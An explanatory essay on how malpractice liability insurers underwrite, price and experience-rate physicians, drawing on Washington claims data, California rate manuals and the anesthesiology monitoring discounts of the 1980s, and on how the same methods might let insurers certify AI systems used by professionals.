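# Liability insurers as de facto certifiers of AI systems in professional use

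## How liability insurance works and how it could come to certify AI

Liability insurance pays for the policyholder's legal defense and for damages the policyholder owes to others. Professionals buy it to cover their own mistakes, and in medicine it is usually called malpractice insurance. Although it is an ordinary commercial product, many doctors and lawyers cannot work without it, so an insurer that rejects an applicant acts much like a licensing board that withholds a license.

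AI systems now do some of the work of these professions. The deployer, meaning the person or organization that uses such a system rather than the developer that built it, may have to answer for its errors in court and will want insurance against that. If hospitals, clients or legislatures required this insurance, insurers would in practice decide which AI systems professionals could use. How well they would decide depends on what they look at when they write a policy. Malpractice insurance is a good place to find out, because some American states collect records of its claims.

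### One policy, from application to renewal

When a surgeon opens a practice and applies for cover, the insurer asks about her specialty, where she will operate and whether patients have sued her before. It uses her answers to decide whether to cover her, at what price and on what conditions, a decision called underwriting.

Part of its purpose is to guard against adverse selection. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines this as people with an above-average chance of loss seeking more cover than others do. If an insurer charged every surgeon the same price, careless surgeons, who know more about their own habits than the insurer does, would get a bargain and buy plenty of cover, while careful surgeons would buy as little as they could. Claims per policy would rise, the insurer would have to raise its price, and more of the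 careful surgeons would drop out.

If the insurer accepts her, she pays a premium and gets a policy with a limit, the most the insurer will pay. According to the American Medical Association (2026), the most common limit in the US is $1 million/$3 million, which means up to $1 million for any one claim and $3 million for all claims in a year. She may also agree to pay a deductible, which is the first part of a loss. The policy contains conditions she must meet for the insurer to pay, and exclusions, which remove named kinds of loss from cover. The insurer may buy reinsurance to pass part of the risk to another company.

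Then a patient alleges that an operation went wrong. The surgeon notifies her insurer, which hires lawyers and sets money aside as a reserve for the eventual cost. The first figure is often a poor guess, and the insurer revises it as it learns more.

Medical malpractice insurance pays for the defense whether or not the insured did anything wrong. *Medical Malpractice Insurance*, an overview from the regulators' association NAIC, notes that insurers spend large sums on bad outcomes that did not result from negligence. The Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *2025 medical malpractice annual report* (2025) covers 2,994 claims on which insurers and self-insurers in the state had spent money and which they closed between 2020 and 2024. They paid the claimant in 47.7% of these claims, with an average payment of $777,650. Defense cost $87,338 on average, and 39% of all defense spending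 went to claims where the claimant received nothing.

Courts resolved only 22 of the 1,428 paid claims. The parties settled 64.3% by negotiation and another 30.9% by arbitration, mediation or private trial. Insurers and claimants' lawyers therefore set most payments for medical errors by agreement.

When the policy expires, usually after a year, the insurer reassesses the surgeon. It may adjust her premium based on her claims record (experience rating) or decline to renew. It also tracks its loss ratio, which is claim costs divided by premiums, across all its policyholders. According to the NAIC's latest annual figures, claims and defense costs took 75.6% of malpractice premiums nationally in 2025. An insurer can profit from covering a surgeon who occasionally harms patients if her premium is high enough.

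### Why the claim comes years after the error

A patient may not know for a long time that anything went wrong. A tumor that a radiologist missed can take years to show itself, and a baby injured at birth may seem well until she fails to walk. The family then has to find a lawyer and an expert witness, and the legal deadline for suing varies with the state and the circumstances, as the malpractice insurer ProAssurance points out in *What's the Difference?* (2024). Claims that closed in Washington in 2024 had been open for 27.1 months on average, the longest since the state began counting in 2008, and that average excludes the time before the insurer heard of the claim.

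Which year's policy pays for an error depends on the type of policy. An occurrence policy covers errors that happen during the policy period, however late the claim is made. A claims-made policy covers claims made during the policy period, provided the error happened on or after a retroactive date stated in the policy.

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Types of Medical Malpractice Insurance Policies* (2008) gives an example in which an accident happens in 2002, the physician realizes in 2004 that a claim is possible and tells the insurer, and the patient sues in 2008. With occurrence cover, the 2002 policy pays, six years after the insurer set its price. With claims-made cover, the 2004 policy pays if it counts a warning of a possible claim as a claim, and the 2008 policy pays if only a demand for money counts. Under either definition, the policy's retroactive date must be no later than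 the day of the accident. A physician who moves between two insurers with different definitions can end up with neither policy covering the claim.

Claims-made cover starts cheap because, in the first year, hardly any of the errors it covers have had time to lead to claims. The premium then rises in steps for about five to eight years until it is close to the price of occurrence cover. A physician who stops buying claims-made cover can still face claims for old errors, and needs either "tail" cover from the old insurer or "nose" cover from the next one.

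Occurrence policies were once the norm. LSU Law's *The Changing Nature of Insurance Coverage* attributes the shift to claims-made policies to the difficulty of projecting losses when claims can arrive several years late. Claims-made cover lets the insurer reprice each year based on recent claims. I suspect most underwriters would agree that the delay would be a bigger problem with AI, because developers replace their models so often that claims on one version could arrive after everyone had stopped using it.

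### What makes the insurer a gatekeeper

The law sometimes requires professionals to carry liability insurance. The Kansas Legislature's statute *Professional liability insurance to be maintained by health care providers* (2023) requires most health care providers to have a policy of at least $500,000 per claim and $1.5 million a year as a condition of an active license. An insurer that ends a provider's coverage must notify the licensing agency.

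English law firms face a stricter rule. Their regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), requires a firm that cannot get indemnity insurance to cease practice. The firm's last insurer must cover it for another 90 days, and the firm may take no new instructions during the final 60. Before 2013 such firms could use an assigned risks pool, which the 90-day period replaced. In the first year 277 firms entered that period, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Solicitors Regulation Authority warning over PI cover*. The SRA later named 136 firms that had failed to renew, according to Legal Futures' *SRA reveals some of 136 firms without PII insurance*, and said that most firms in the 90-day period had closed in an orderly way.

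The English regulator also restricts insurers, though. The SRA rules require cover of at least £2 million or £3 million per claim, depending on the type of firm, and six years of cover after a firm shuts. Insurers can exclude only what the rules list, and they cannot refuse a claim on the grounds that the firm lied on its application or broke a condition of the policy. An insurer's leverage over a law firm therefore comes almost entirely from deciding whether to offer cover and at what price.

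Elsewhere, other businesses require the insurance. Texas law does not require physicians to carry malpractice insurance, but hospitals require it for admitting privileges, and employers and health insurers require it in their contracts, according to *What's the difference between claims made and occurrence?* by TMLT, a Texas malpractice insurer. Maryland does not require medical professionals to carry it either. Insurers there apply their own rules to each applicant and check eligibility again before renewal, according to *Medical Professional Liability Insurance*, a guide from the state's People's Insurance Counsel Division.

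An insurer's refusal to provide coverage can close a practice without any action by a regulator. The Vicksburg Post's *Rolling Fork clinic loses malpractice insurance* (2003) describes a rural Mississippi clinic that shut because its only physician's policy was expiring and the insurer would not renew it, which left hundreds of residents struggling to find care. The price of coverage can have much the same effect. Shanahan (2026), in *New Hampshire report identifies key factors forcing birth centers to close*, covers a University of New Hampshire study that named malpractice insurance as a main cause of closures among freestanding birth centers, along with low reimbursements and low patient numbers.

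Organizations can avoid an insurer's scrutiny by insuring themselves, which means paying claims out of their own money. Self-insured organizations accounted for 1,212 of Washington's 2,994 closed claims, and Kansas exempts them from its mandate. ProPublica found that the hospital company Prospect had insured itself with no legal duty to prove that it could pay. Large hospital systems and technology companies would be among the heaviest deployers of AI, and they are also best able to insure themselves.

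### Licensing, certifying and underwriting

A licensing body has public authority to decide who may practice. A certifier states that a person or product has met a set standard, and other people rely on that statement. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, is the usual example. An insurance underwriter decides privately whether to cover a risk and what premium to charge. A hospital that asks a surgeon for proof of insurance treats that decision as a kind of certificate, but it learns only that an insurer agreed to cover the surgeon, at a premium the hospital never sees.

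Insurance costs can keep professionals from offering a service they are licensed to provide. KFF Health News' *Rising Malpractice Premiums Price Small Clinics Out of Gender-Affirming Care for Minors* describes clinics that could lawfully offer this care but could not afford to insure it. An official of the insurers' trade association told the reporters that premiums reflect "the level of financial risk incurred by the insured." Massachusetts responded with a law that stops insurers from raising a provider's rates for offering care that other states have banned.

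For AI, the more worrying gap is between underwriting and safety. An insurer assesses whether a risk is profitable at a given price, so it counts harm only when somebody claims for it. The amount also depends on who was hurt. In Washington, the average payment was $2 million for claimants under 21 and $571,292 for older claimants. After a death, compensation for economic loss depends largely on the income and services the patient would have provided, which may be very little for a retired person.

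One hypothetical AI system advises nursing homes on whether to send sick residents to hospital, and its errors cause fifty avoidable deaths a year. The residents were old and ill, most families assume the deaths were natural, and lawyers see little money in the cases. One family sues and gets a settlement. A second hypothetical system monitors babies during labor and causes two severe brain injuries a year. Both families sue and receive compensation.

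At the Washington averages, a paid death claim costs about $979,000 plus $99,000 for the defense, so the hypothetical nursing-home system, with one paid claim a year, would cost its insurer roughly $1.1 million a year. The most severe permanent injuries cost $3.28 million each plus $225,000 for the defense, so the labor-ward system's two claims would cost $7 million. The nursing-home system is therefore the better risk for an insurer, at less than a sixth of the cost, even though it kills fifty people. A far-sighted insurer might worry that a lawyer would spot the pattern and bring all fifty cases together, but it could not learn of that danger from its claims data.

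A blameless system will also attract lawsuits if it happens to be in use when many bad outcomes occur, and the insurer has to pay to defend against them.

### What an insurer can do besides pay

Once the insurer bears the loss, the policyholder has less reason to take care. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers have built up a set of tools against it and against bad risks in general. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists most of them. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, and scholars dispute how often the tools reduce harm overall.) Applied to a deployer of AI, they would look something like this:

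- Price: a deployer whose system makes fewer costly errors pays a lower premium, if the insurer can tell.
- Deductible: the deployer pays the first part of every loss, so mistakes still hurt.
- Condition: cover depends on a stated practice, for instance that a physician reads the system's advice before a patient acts on it.
- Inspection: the insurer examines the system and how staff use it, before the policy starts or while it runs.
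- Exclusion: the policy leaves out a named kind of loss. This protects the insurer, but the deployer may simply carry on uninsured.
- Refusal, which matters only as much as the hospitals, clients or laws that insist on cover.

An insurer could come to certify AI through the premiums it charges and the conditions it sets for cover. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) argues that premiums tied to safety standards and certification would give developers a financial reason to build responsibly. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on an OECD website, goes further and urges insurers to make sound risk management a prerequisite for full cover. A deployer would then have to show an insurer its test results and procedures, and a client who saw the policy could infer that an insurer with money at stake had checked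 them.

AI makes liability harder to insure in three ways. Few claims over AI errors have been resolved, so insurers have little data for setting prices. Losses may be correlated, because many applications can depend on one model, and its failure can cause losses for many policyholders at once. Moral hazard may also be severe, because deployers have less reason to spend time and money checking an AI system's work once an insurer pays for the mistakes.

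## How a malpractice insurer prices a physician

A malpractice insurer sets most of a surgeon's premium before it considers whether patients have sued her. It starts with the kind of work she does and where she does it, then adjusts for how much coverage she wants and how long she has been covered. According to Werner and Modlin's pricing textbook, the goal is a premium that covers the losses and expenses the insurer expects from the policy and leaves the profit it wants.

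Insurers in California and several other places must file their rates with a regulator, so anyone can follow the arithmetic.

### From the base rate to her premium

The insurer bases its starting price on the combined claims of all its policyholders. The Medical Insurance Exchange of California's *Prior Approval Rate Application* (2011) lists 487 new claims in 2010 on 4,315 units of exposure, where a unit is roughly one physician insured for a year. Many of those claims were still open, so the company multiplied the year's losses by 1.381 to allow for their growth. It multiplied losses from 2008, which it knew much better, by only 1.044.

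By 2023 the same company, known as MIEC, had a base rate of $7,207 a year, according to TDIA's *Compare four California malpractice rate filings*. An internist in San Francisco pays that rate before any individual adjustments. For other specialties, MIEC multiplies the base rate by a relativity, which is 0.40 for a psychiatrist, 3.60 for a general surgeon and 9.50 for a neurosurgeon. It then multiplies the result by a territory factor, which is 1.9 in Los Angeles. A general surgeon there pays $7,207 × 3.60 × 1.9, or $49,296, before individual adjustments.

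A physician's rate class depends on the procedures she performs as well as her title. Under the Louisiana Patient's Compensation Fund's *Rate Manual* (2025), a physician who fits two classes pays the higher rate. Adding one procedure can raise the rate substantially. According to TDIA's rate table, The Doctors Company, California's largest malpractice insurer, charges $6,784 for a dermatologist in Los Angeles and $25,075 for one who does liposuction.

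The Doctors Company also charges more when supervision is weaker. It charges a nurse midwife 8.7% of the obstetrician's rate under direct physician supervision and 17.5% under indirect supervision.

The remaining steps are easiest to follow in this company's California manual, which TDIA's *Buying medical malpractice insurance* describes in detail. The manual, which the regulator approved in 2014, combines specialty and territory into one dollar figure. The company's Los Angeles rates were still the same in 2025. The surgeon in this example is in her second year of private practice and wants a limit above the usual $1 million/$3 million.

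| Step | Multiply by | Annual premium |
|---|---|---|
| General surgery, Los Angeles, $1M/$3M limit | | $41,775 |
| Limit raised to $2M/$5M | 1.25 | $52,219 |
| Second year of claims-made cover | 0.60 | $31,331 |
| Credit for a physician new to practice, second year | 0.75 | $23,498 |

The factor of 0.60 comes from The Doctors Company's *District of Columbia Rate and Rule Revision* (2008). The current California factor may differ, so the total is only an illustration. In the District of Columbia manual, the factor rises from 0.35 in the first year to 1 in the fifth. It starts at 0.21 if the policy counts only a patient's demand as a claim, not a physician's report of an incident.

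Higher limits are cheap because few claims are big enough to reach them. In that manual, cover of $10 million per claim costs less than twice as much as cover of $1 million.

Finally, the underwriter can apply schedule rating, raising or lowering the premium based on her judgment of the particular practice. In California, a change of more than 25% requires "convincing factual evidence". Within that range, the surgeon in the table could pay from $17,624 to $29,373.

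If nobody makes a claim against her, she can later earn a claims-free credit of 5% to 25%. By then she has lost the newcomer's credit and her policy has matured, so at the same rates she would pay between $39,164 and $49,608, an increase of at least two-thirds.

A physician can get another 5% or 10% off her premium by joining an eligible association or completing an approved risk management program. These discounts are weak evidence that she is safe, though insurers have sometimes rewarded more substantial precautions, such as anesthesiologists' monitoring equipment.

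### Same surgeon, different price

Location can affect a surgeon's premium more than anything the surgeon does. Hardiman (2026), in *For the seventh consecutive year, medical liability premiums continue to rise*, gives 2025 manual premiums, before credits and surcharges, from one insurer in each of several areas. A general surgeon's was $41,775 in Los Angeles, $155,509 on Long Island and $243,988 in Miami. No credit that the California manual offers a full-time surgeon would close a gap of that size. Even an internist's premium in Miami, $59,736, was higher than a general surgeon's in Los Angeles. Hardiman thinks California's premiums are low mainly because the state caps damages for pain and suffering.

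Insurers also price the same physician differently. Wunder and Pileggi (2026) compiled what three insurers were collecting in two Indiana counties in July 2026. For an emergency physician who does no major surgery, the figures ran from $15,305 to $21,186. In California, The Doctors Company charges an internist more in San Diego than in Los Angeles, while the three other insurers in TDIA's comparison do the reverse. Some of this variation comes from differences in the manuals' dates and the mix of policyholders. Still, the insurers disagree despite having decades of claims to work from, and a hospital that learned a surgeon's premium would have trouble knowing what to infer about her.

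### Insurers that lose money on underwriting

Malpractice premiums do not currently cover insurers' costs. Insurers that focus on malpractice had an underwriting loss of $712 million in 2025, up from $546 million in 2024. Their premiums grew 3.6% to $9.4 billion. These figures come from the rating agency AM Best and are summarized in *US MPL Insurers Face Losses as Claims Severity Rises* (2026), where MPL stands for medical professional liability.

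Milliman's *MPL Insurance Industry Update* (2026) covers 194 specialist malpractice insurers and puts their combined ratio for the first quarter of 2026 at 112%, meaning they spent $1.12 on claims, expenses and policyholder dividends for every dollar of premium. They still made $1.6 billion in net income because they invest premiums during the years before claims fall due. Their surplus, the assets they hold beyond what they owe, reached $24.4 billion.

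The problem is the growing size of claims. The MPL Association's *Industry Update 2025 Financial Results* estimates that the number of open claims has fallen by about 10% since 2021, while the average amount still to be paid on each has grown by about 4% a year. Very large verdicts are part of the problem. MCIC's *Affordability and Availability of Medical MPL Insurance* (2026) counts 55 verdicts of $10 million or more in 2025, up from 26 in 2015.

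Insurers have responded slowly. Hardiman found that 39.9% of reported premiums rose in 2025, mostly by less than 10%. In Pennsylvania, where prices are climbing fastest, ProAssurance requested a 20.7% increase although its calculations indicated 47.4%, according to PAMED's *Requested Malpractice Insurance Rate Increases Shared by JUA* (2025). Competitors and regulators hold prices down, and investment income lets an insurer charge too little for years. An AI system's premium could therefore be a misleading measure of its safety.

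### How much one record can tell

Malpractice claims are rare. In 2024, 1.8% of physicians said they had been sued in the previous 12 months, down from a yearly average of 7.4% between 1991 and 2005 (Henry, *For 7th straight year, medical liability insurance premiums climb*). So an insurer that wants to price a surgeon on their own record (experience rating) usually has only years without claims to work with.

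The following example is invented. Surgeons in some specialty average 0.05 claims a year, or one every 20 years. The insurer treats each new surgeon as if it had already watched her for 20 years and seen one claim, and then adds what really happens:

estimated claims per year = (1 + her claims) / (20 + her years of practice)

An insurer can estimate a surgeon's yearly claim rate as (claims + 1) / (years + 20). On the day she starts, the estimate is 1/20, or 0.05, which is the average. After ten years it is 0.033 if she has had no claims, 0.067 with one claim, and 0.10, twice the average, with two. The formula is exact if claims arrive at random at a steady rate for each surgeon and the surgeons' true rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. Actuaries call this weighting of her own record against the average "credibility." Her record gets one third of the weight after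 ten years and half after twenty.

Such caution makes sense because a surgeon's claims record depends so much on luck. Over ten years, an average surgeon in this example would average half a claim. By chance alone, about 61% of such surgeons would have no claims in that time, and 9% would have two or more. Among surgeons with twice the expected number of claims, 37% would also have none.

New York has put experience rating into its regulations. Under the *Department of Financial Services merit rating plan model* in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, an insurer gives a physician one point for each chargeable paid claim in the past ten years. Two points add between nothing and 15% to the premium, depending on specialty and region, and seven points triple it. Discipline also raises the premium, by 50% for a physician on probation and by 75% for one whose license a state has suspended.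 A physician can appeal, and the insurer must reduce or waive points that are "not truly predictive of future claims."

That surcharge is much smaller than the increase under the invented formula, which doubles the estimate after two claims in ten years. With the same average, the formula would produce a 15% surcharge only if the insurer gave that average the weight of 190 years of observation instead of 20. New York also counts only paid claims, which are rarer than claims in general, so one might expect each to raise the premium more.

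### Are some physicians prone to claims?

New York's plan grew out of a 1980s argument over experience rating. Supporters said that without it, careful physicians subsidize careless ones, who then have little financial reason to improve. Opponents replied that it punishes bad luck, which is what physicians buy insurance against, and penalizes those who take on the hardest patients. According to the *Preamble* to New York's rules, some insurers had a formal plan while others added surcharges as they saw fit. The state imposed a single plan from 1986, intending surcharges on some physicians to pay for lower base rates for everyone. It later allowed insurers to use their own plans.

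The evidence favors the supporters on one point, that a physician's claims record helps predict later claims. *Medical Malpractice Experience of Physicians* (Sloan et al., 1989) found that Florida physicians with bad records in the late 1970s also had worse records in the early 1980s. Physicians with prestigious credentials did not have fewer claims.

*Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert and colleagues, 2016), the best-known modern study, analyzed 66,426 claims paid for 54,099 physicians across the US from 2005 to 2014. About 1% of all physicians had two or more paid claims, and they accounted for 32% of the total. If claims had been distributed at random among some 900,000 physicians, those with repeat claims would have accounted for only about 7%. Specialty explains part of the difference, as neurosurgeons are at far greater risk than internists,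 but the pattern remained after adjustment for specialty. Physicians with three paid claims were about three times as likely to have another as physicians with one, and had a 24% chance of another within two years.

Insurers could not prevent a third of malpractice payments by refusing to cover the 1% of physicians responsible for them, because nobody knows who belongs to that 1% until the second claim arrives. If insurers had driven every physician out of practice at the first paid claim, they would have prevented at most the 12,327 later claims in the study, under 19% of the total. They would also have removed 54,099 physicians, 84% of whom had no second paid claim in those ten years. Waiting for three claims is fairer to physicians but prevents much less, and about three-quarters of the physicians removed would still have gone the next two years without another claim.

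Insurers do not push many physicians with several paid claims out of practice. Studdert and colleagues found in *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims* (2019) that these physicians were more likely than others to stop practicing or move into solo practice, but most kept treating patients.

### What a claims record misses

Even a long claims record is a poor measure of a physician's errors. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) reviewed more than 30,000 hospital records from New York and matched them to malpractice claims. Fewer than 2% of the negligent injuries it identified had led to a claim. The data are from 1984 and the proportion may have changed, but it would have to be far higher before a clean record showed that a physician had harmed nobody.

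Other claims involve no error. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert and colleagues had physicians review 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. The reviewers found no error in 37%. Insurers had paid nothing on most of those, which is a reason to count only paid claims, as New York does. But they had also paid nothing on 27% of the claims in which an error injured the patient.

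Henry reports that nearly 75% of general surgeons aged 55 and over have been sued at least once, and that 65% of claims between 2016 and 2018 were dropped, withdrawn or dismissed. Both figures come from the American Medical Association, which campaigns for limits on malpractice suits, but they are roughly consistent with Washington State's finding that fewer than half of closed claims led to payment.

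The record is also old, because claims arrive and close so late. Under New York's plan, an insurer ignores any claim settled more than ten years after the injury.

### The National Practitioner Data Bank and the insurers' own files

Studdert and colleagues could study the whole country because the federal government keeps records of malpractice payments in the National Practitioner Data Bank. Congress created the Data Bank in 1986, and it opened in 1990. Any insurer that pays a malpractice claim on behalf of a named practitioner must report the payment, however small. Licensing boards and hospitals also report serious discipline. A hospital must check the Data Bank when a physician applies to work there and every two years afterwards. The public can download the data, but only without names.

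Malpractice insurers must report the payments they make to the National Practitioner Data Bank but, unlike hospitals, cannot search it. To learn a physician's claims history, they rely on what she writes on her application and on loss runs, which are lists of past claims from her previous insurers.

The Data Bank also has a well-known gap. If a hospital settles in its own name and the claimant drops the physician from the case, nobody has to report the physician to it.

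A payment report contains little detail about what went wrong, so insurers also pool their claim files. The MPL Association, their trade body, has run a data-sharing project since 1985. At Candello, a service of the insurer for Harvard's hospitals, clinically trained staff read the files and code what contributed to each injury, such as a missed test result or a poor handover between shifts. Some states also collect claims. The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation publishes an annual report based on the state's claims database, most recently in 2025. The Illinois Department of Insurance collects claims to monitor a line of insurance it calls "long-tailed and volatile."

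### Using the same method on an AI system

Much of the rate manual would carry over easily to AI. An insurer could replace the physician's specialty with the system's task and keep the territory as it is, since Miami juries would still hear Miami claims. It would have to charge by use instead of by the year, because a radiologist's premium covers what one person can read and a system has no such limit. Louisiana's fund already lets emergency physicians pay per patient visit. An insurer could also follow the precedent of the midwife's rate and charge more for a system whose advice no physician checks.

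A widely used AI system would also build up a claims record far faster than any surgeon. In another invented example, a system advises on two million patient visits a year, and one visit in 100,000 leads to a claim. That makes 20 claims a year, and a surgeon who averages 0.05 claims a year would need 400 years to reach that number. With numbers like these, an insurer could tell a good system from one with twice the claim rate from a single year of use, once that year's claims had come in.

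The delay before claims close makes an AI system harder to price than a surgeon. Claims in Washington take an average of 27 months to close, so if the developer releases a new version every six months, at least four newer versions will have come out by then. The formula works for the surgeon because she changes little from year to year. A software update can remove a common error or introduce one, so the insurer has to guess how much of the old record still applies.

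When a physician in New York moves to a lower-rated specialty, her insurer stops counting past claims unrelated to her new work. To apply a similar rule to an AI system, an insurer would have to decide whether the latest version still makes the error behind an old claim. The claim file cannot settle that, so somebody would have to test the new version.

Existing databases would not help insurers much in compiling an AI system's claims history. The National Practitioner Data Bank lists payments by practitioner, so a payment for an AI system's mistake would appear under the name of the physician who followed its advice, or not at all if the hospital settled alone. Each hospital's insurer would see only a few of the system's claims. To assemble the full history, insurers would have to pool their files and note, for each claim, which system and version the physician used.

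## Anesthesiologists, monitoring equipment and premium discounts

In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists were among the worst risks for malpractice insurers. They made up 3% of insured physicians but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries, according to Cheney (1999), in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*. In many of the most expensive claims, the patient's brain had gone without oxygen and nobody in the operating room had noticed in time.

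Two new devices could warn of breathing problems. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin to measure how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, so it quickly shows if the breathing tube has gone into the esophagus instead of the windpipe. By 1990 insurers in at least seven states were giving anesthesiologists a discount for using one or both, and anesthesiologists' premiums had fallen sharply. Physicians did more than insurers to make anesthesia safer, and how much the devices helped is still in dispute.

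### A request from Harvard's insurer

Hospitals affiliated with Harvard Medical School get their malpractice insurance from CRICO, which the Harvard medical community owns. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) reports that anesthesiologists were 3% of the faculty there but accounted for over 12% of the payouts. In the mid-1980s CRICO's head of loss prevention, James Holzer, asked the hospitals' chiefs of anesthesia to address the injuries behind the claims.

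Jeffrey Cooper, a researcher who served on the committee that studied CRICO's malpractice claims, describes its work in a letter published by PSQH, *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*. At the time, most insurers and physicians' groups dealt with malpractice costs by fighting claims and lobbying for limits on payouts. CRICO gave the committee's chair, John Eichhorn, access to its closed claims, and the committee concluded that the most important common problem was failure to monitor the patient.

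Harvard's anesthesia department adopted minimum standards on March 25, 1985, a date recorded in APSF's *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring* (APSF is the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, which leaders of the specialty set up in the same period). The summary by Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*, lists what they required:

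- an anesthetist in the room throughout
- blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and a continuous electrocardiogram
- continuous monitoring of breathing and circulation, by any of several methods
- an alarm for a disconnected ventilator, an oxygen analyzer on every machine, and a thermometer within reach

Most anesthesiologists were already doing most of this, but some were not. Eichhorn recalls that practitioners would occasionally leave a patient on a ventilator to take a break, and that others did a crossword and glanced around every five minutes or so.

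Cooper writes that the committee left the pulse oximeter off the list to get a first set of rules accepted, because it expected influential older colleagues to resist any device they thought unnecessary. The decision almost split the committee.

### Who began the Closed Claims Project

Ellison Pierce, president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) in 1984, proposed a committee on standards of care. Eichhorn became its secretary and brought along the Harvard draft. The society adopted national standards in October 1986. The standards "encouraged" oximetry and capnography but required neither, because the committee thought it impractical to mandate equipment that Eichhorn described at the time as "very expensive" and that might also be in short supply. The society made oximetry mandatory in 1989 and capnography later.

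The word "standards" gave the document legal force. An anesthesiologist who deliberately ignored a guideline could argue about it in court, but one who ignored a published standard of care and injured a patient was, in Eichhorn's view, certain to lose. Every anesthesiologist in the country faced that risk, whether or not an insurer offered a discount.

Pierce also started the Closed Claims Project, a national study of insurers' files on anesthesia injuries. According to Ward (1986), in *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data*, the idea came from a lawyer, who suggested to a friend, a trainee anesthesiologist in Seattle, that insurers' files would show what was going wrong. The trainee and Ward, a professor there, read a decade of Washington State claims from the insurer Aetna. Their results persuaded the ASA's officers to attempt a national survey.

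Insurers opened their files to the project but did not start or fund it. Cheney, who directed it, states that the society provided all the funding, and Posner (2001), in *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution*, confirms that the society paid for the project and its members did the work. Practicing anesthesiologists volunteered to visit the insurers' offices and fill in a standard form for each claim. By 1999 they had covered more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organizations.

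The files contained patterns that no single hospital could have noticed. In 14 of the first 900 claims, a young, healthy patient's heart had suddenly stopped under spinal anesthesia. The staff had responded properly given what was known at the time, but six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. Cheney's group suspected that chest compressions did not push enough blood to the brain in these patients, and recommended giving epinephrine earlier.

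A more common disaster was a breathing tube placed in the esophagus. Ward reported that in 29 of the first 432 claims, nobody recognized this mistake before the patient died or suffered brain damage. In 18 of those cases, somebody had listened to both sides of the chest, the usual check, and still missed the error. The failures of this check are a good argument for a capnograph. The ASA's committee considered findings like this when it made the monitors mandatory, though Cheney says it might have written the same rules without such findings.

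### What insurers paid for

*Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) is the fullest record of the discounts. In 1987 the Massachusetts insurance commissioner approved an agreement between the Massachusetts Society of Anesthesiologists and the Joint Underwriting Association (JUA), a state-controlled insurer that covered physicians. Anesthesiologists who joined would follow the ASA's standards and use oximetry and capnography where appropriate, in return for 20% off an occurrence policy or 15% off a claims-made policy. Other specialties had asked for similar deals, but the JUA accepted only anesthesiology as a test.

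The JUA also cut anesthesiologists' relativity, which here means their rate as a multiple of the lowest-risk physicians' rate. The last column below shows Turpin's figures after the 20% discount.

| Policy year | Relativity | Annual premium | With 20% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 1988 | 5 | $24,268 | $19,414 |
| From July 1988 | 4 | $20,210 | $16,168 |
| From July 1989 | 3.5 | $20,088 | $16,070 |
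| From July 1990 | 3 | $17,219 | $13,775 |

The relativity fell by 40%, but the premium fell by only 29% because the base rate rose. Dividing each premium by its relativity gives a base rate of about $4,850 at the start and $5,740 at the end.

Turpin implies that only anesthesiologists who followed the standards got the lower relativity. Pierce (1987), in *Good News and Bad News on Safety*, describes a planned cut for the whole specialty, plus a discount for those who followed the standards, and Turpin's own forecast for 1991 assumes the same. If Pierce is right, an anesthesiologist who ignored the standards in 1990 missed a discount of $3,444 a year but still benefited from the lower relativity that resulted from colleagues' better record.

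Even so, the Massachusetts scheme went further than the profession did. In 1987 the ASA only encouraged oximetry and capnography, while the JUA was already giving physicians premium discounts for using them.

Sometimes the hospital, not the physician, had to buy the equipment. In *Plans Outlined to Help Departments Get Needed Safety Hardware*, Cass (1987) offers anesthesiologists strategies for persuading whoever controlled their hospital's capital budget. Cass was the JUA's risk manager, so the insurer evidently knew that a discount for the anesthesiologist would not by itself get a monitor into the operating room.

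In 1987, the physicians' insurer TMLT began offering a 6% discount to Texas anesthesiologists who agreed to monitor patients according to the ASA's standards. By 1990 it had raised the discount to 25%. Anesthesiologists could still work without the monitors if they paid the full price. In Louisiana, the insurer LAMMICO had also made oximeters voluntary, but in 1990 it began to require them and gave a 20% discount in return.

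The Louisiana rule is the closest of these to certification, since a physician who refused to comply had to look for another insurer. But the ASA had already made oximetry mandatory, so LAMMICO was enforcing the profession's rule, which an anesthesiologist could already be sued for breaking.

An Alabama insurer gave a 20% premium discount to anesthesiologists who used both monitors and documented their use, which at least created a record to check. A Colorado insurer issued safety guidelines without requiring them or offering a discount, and reported that claims against its anesthesiologists fell anyway.

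At Harvard, CRICO reclassified the whole specialty. Holzer (1989), in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, announced that anesthesiologists would pay half of what their 1985 rating group would have been charged, and that this, combined with a reduction for all specialties, would lower their premiums by 33% in one year. Hyman and Silver (2005), in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.*, report a drop from $17,690 to $11,750. Holzer was confident that the specialty's safety campaign deserved the credit, but added that he was speaking "without benefit of scientific analysis".

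### A discount for practicing on a mannequin

CRICO later offered anesthesiologists a premium discount for training, according to an APSF article by McCarthy, CRICO's chief executive, and Cooper. In 2000 the chairs of Harvard's anesthesia departments asked for a lower premium for colleagues who took a simulation course in handling emergencies, and CRICO agreed to a 6% discount. In the eight-hour course, anesthesiologists worked through four realistic scenarios and discussed the video after each. They had to repeat the course every three years to keep the discount.

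About a quarter of CRICO's anesthesiologists had already had such training, and its data suggested that they had a better claims record than the rest. CRICO did not scrutinize those data scientifically. Its actuaries later compared participants in the new program with "the relatively few" who had stayed out, concluded that the training worked, and raised the discount to 19%, starting in 2007. According to Cooper's letter, the later difference was 35%.

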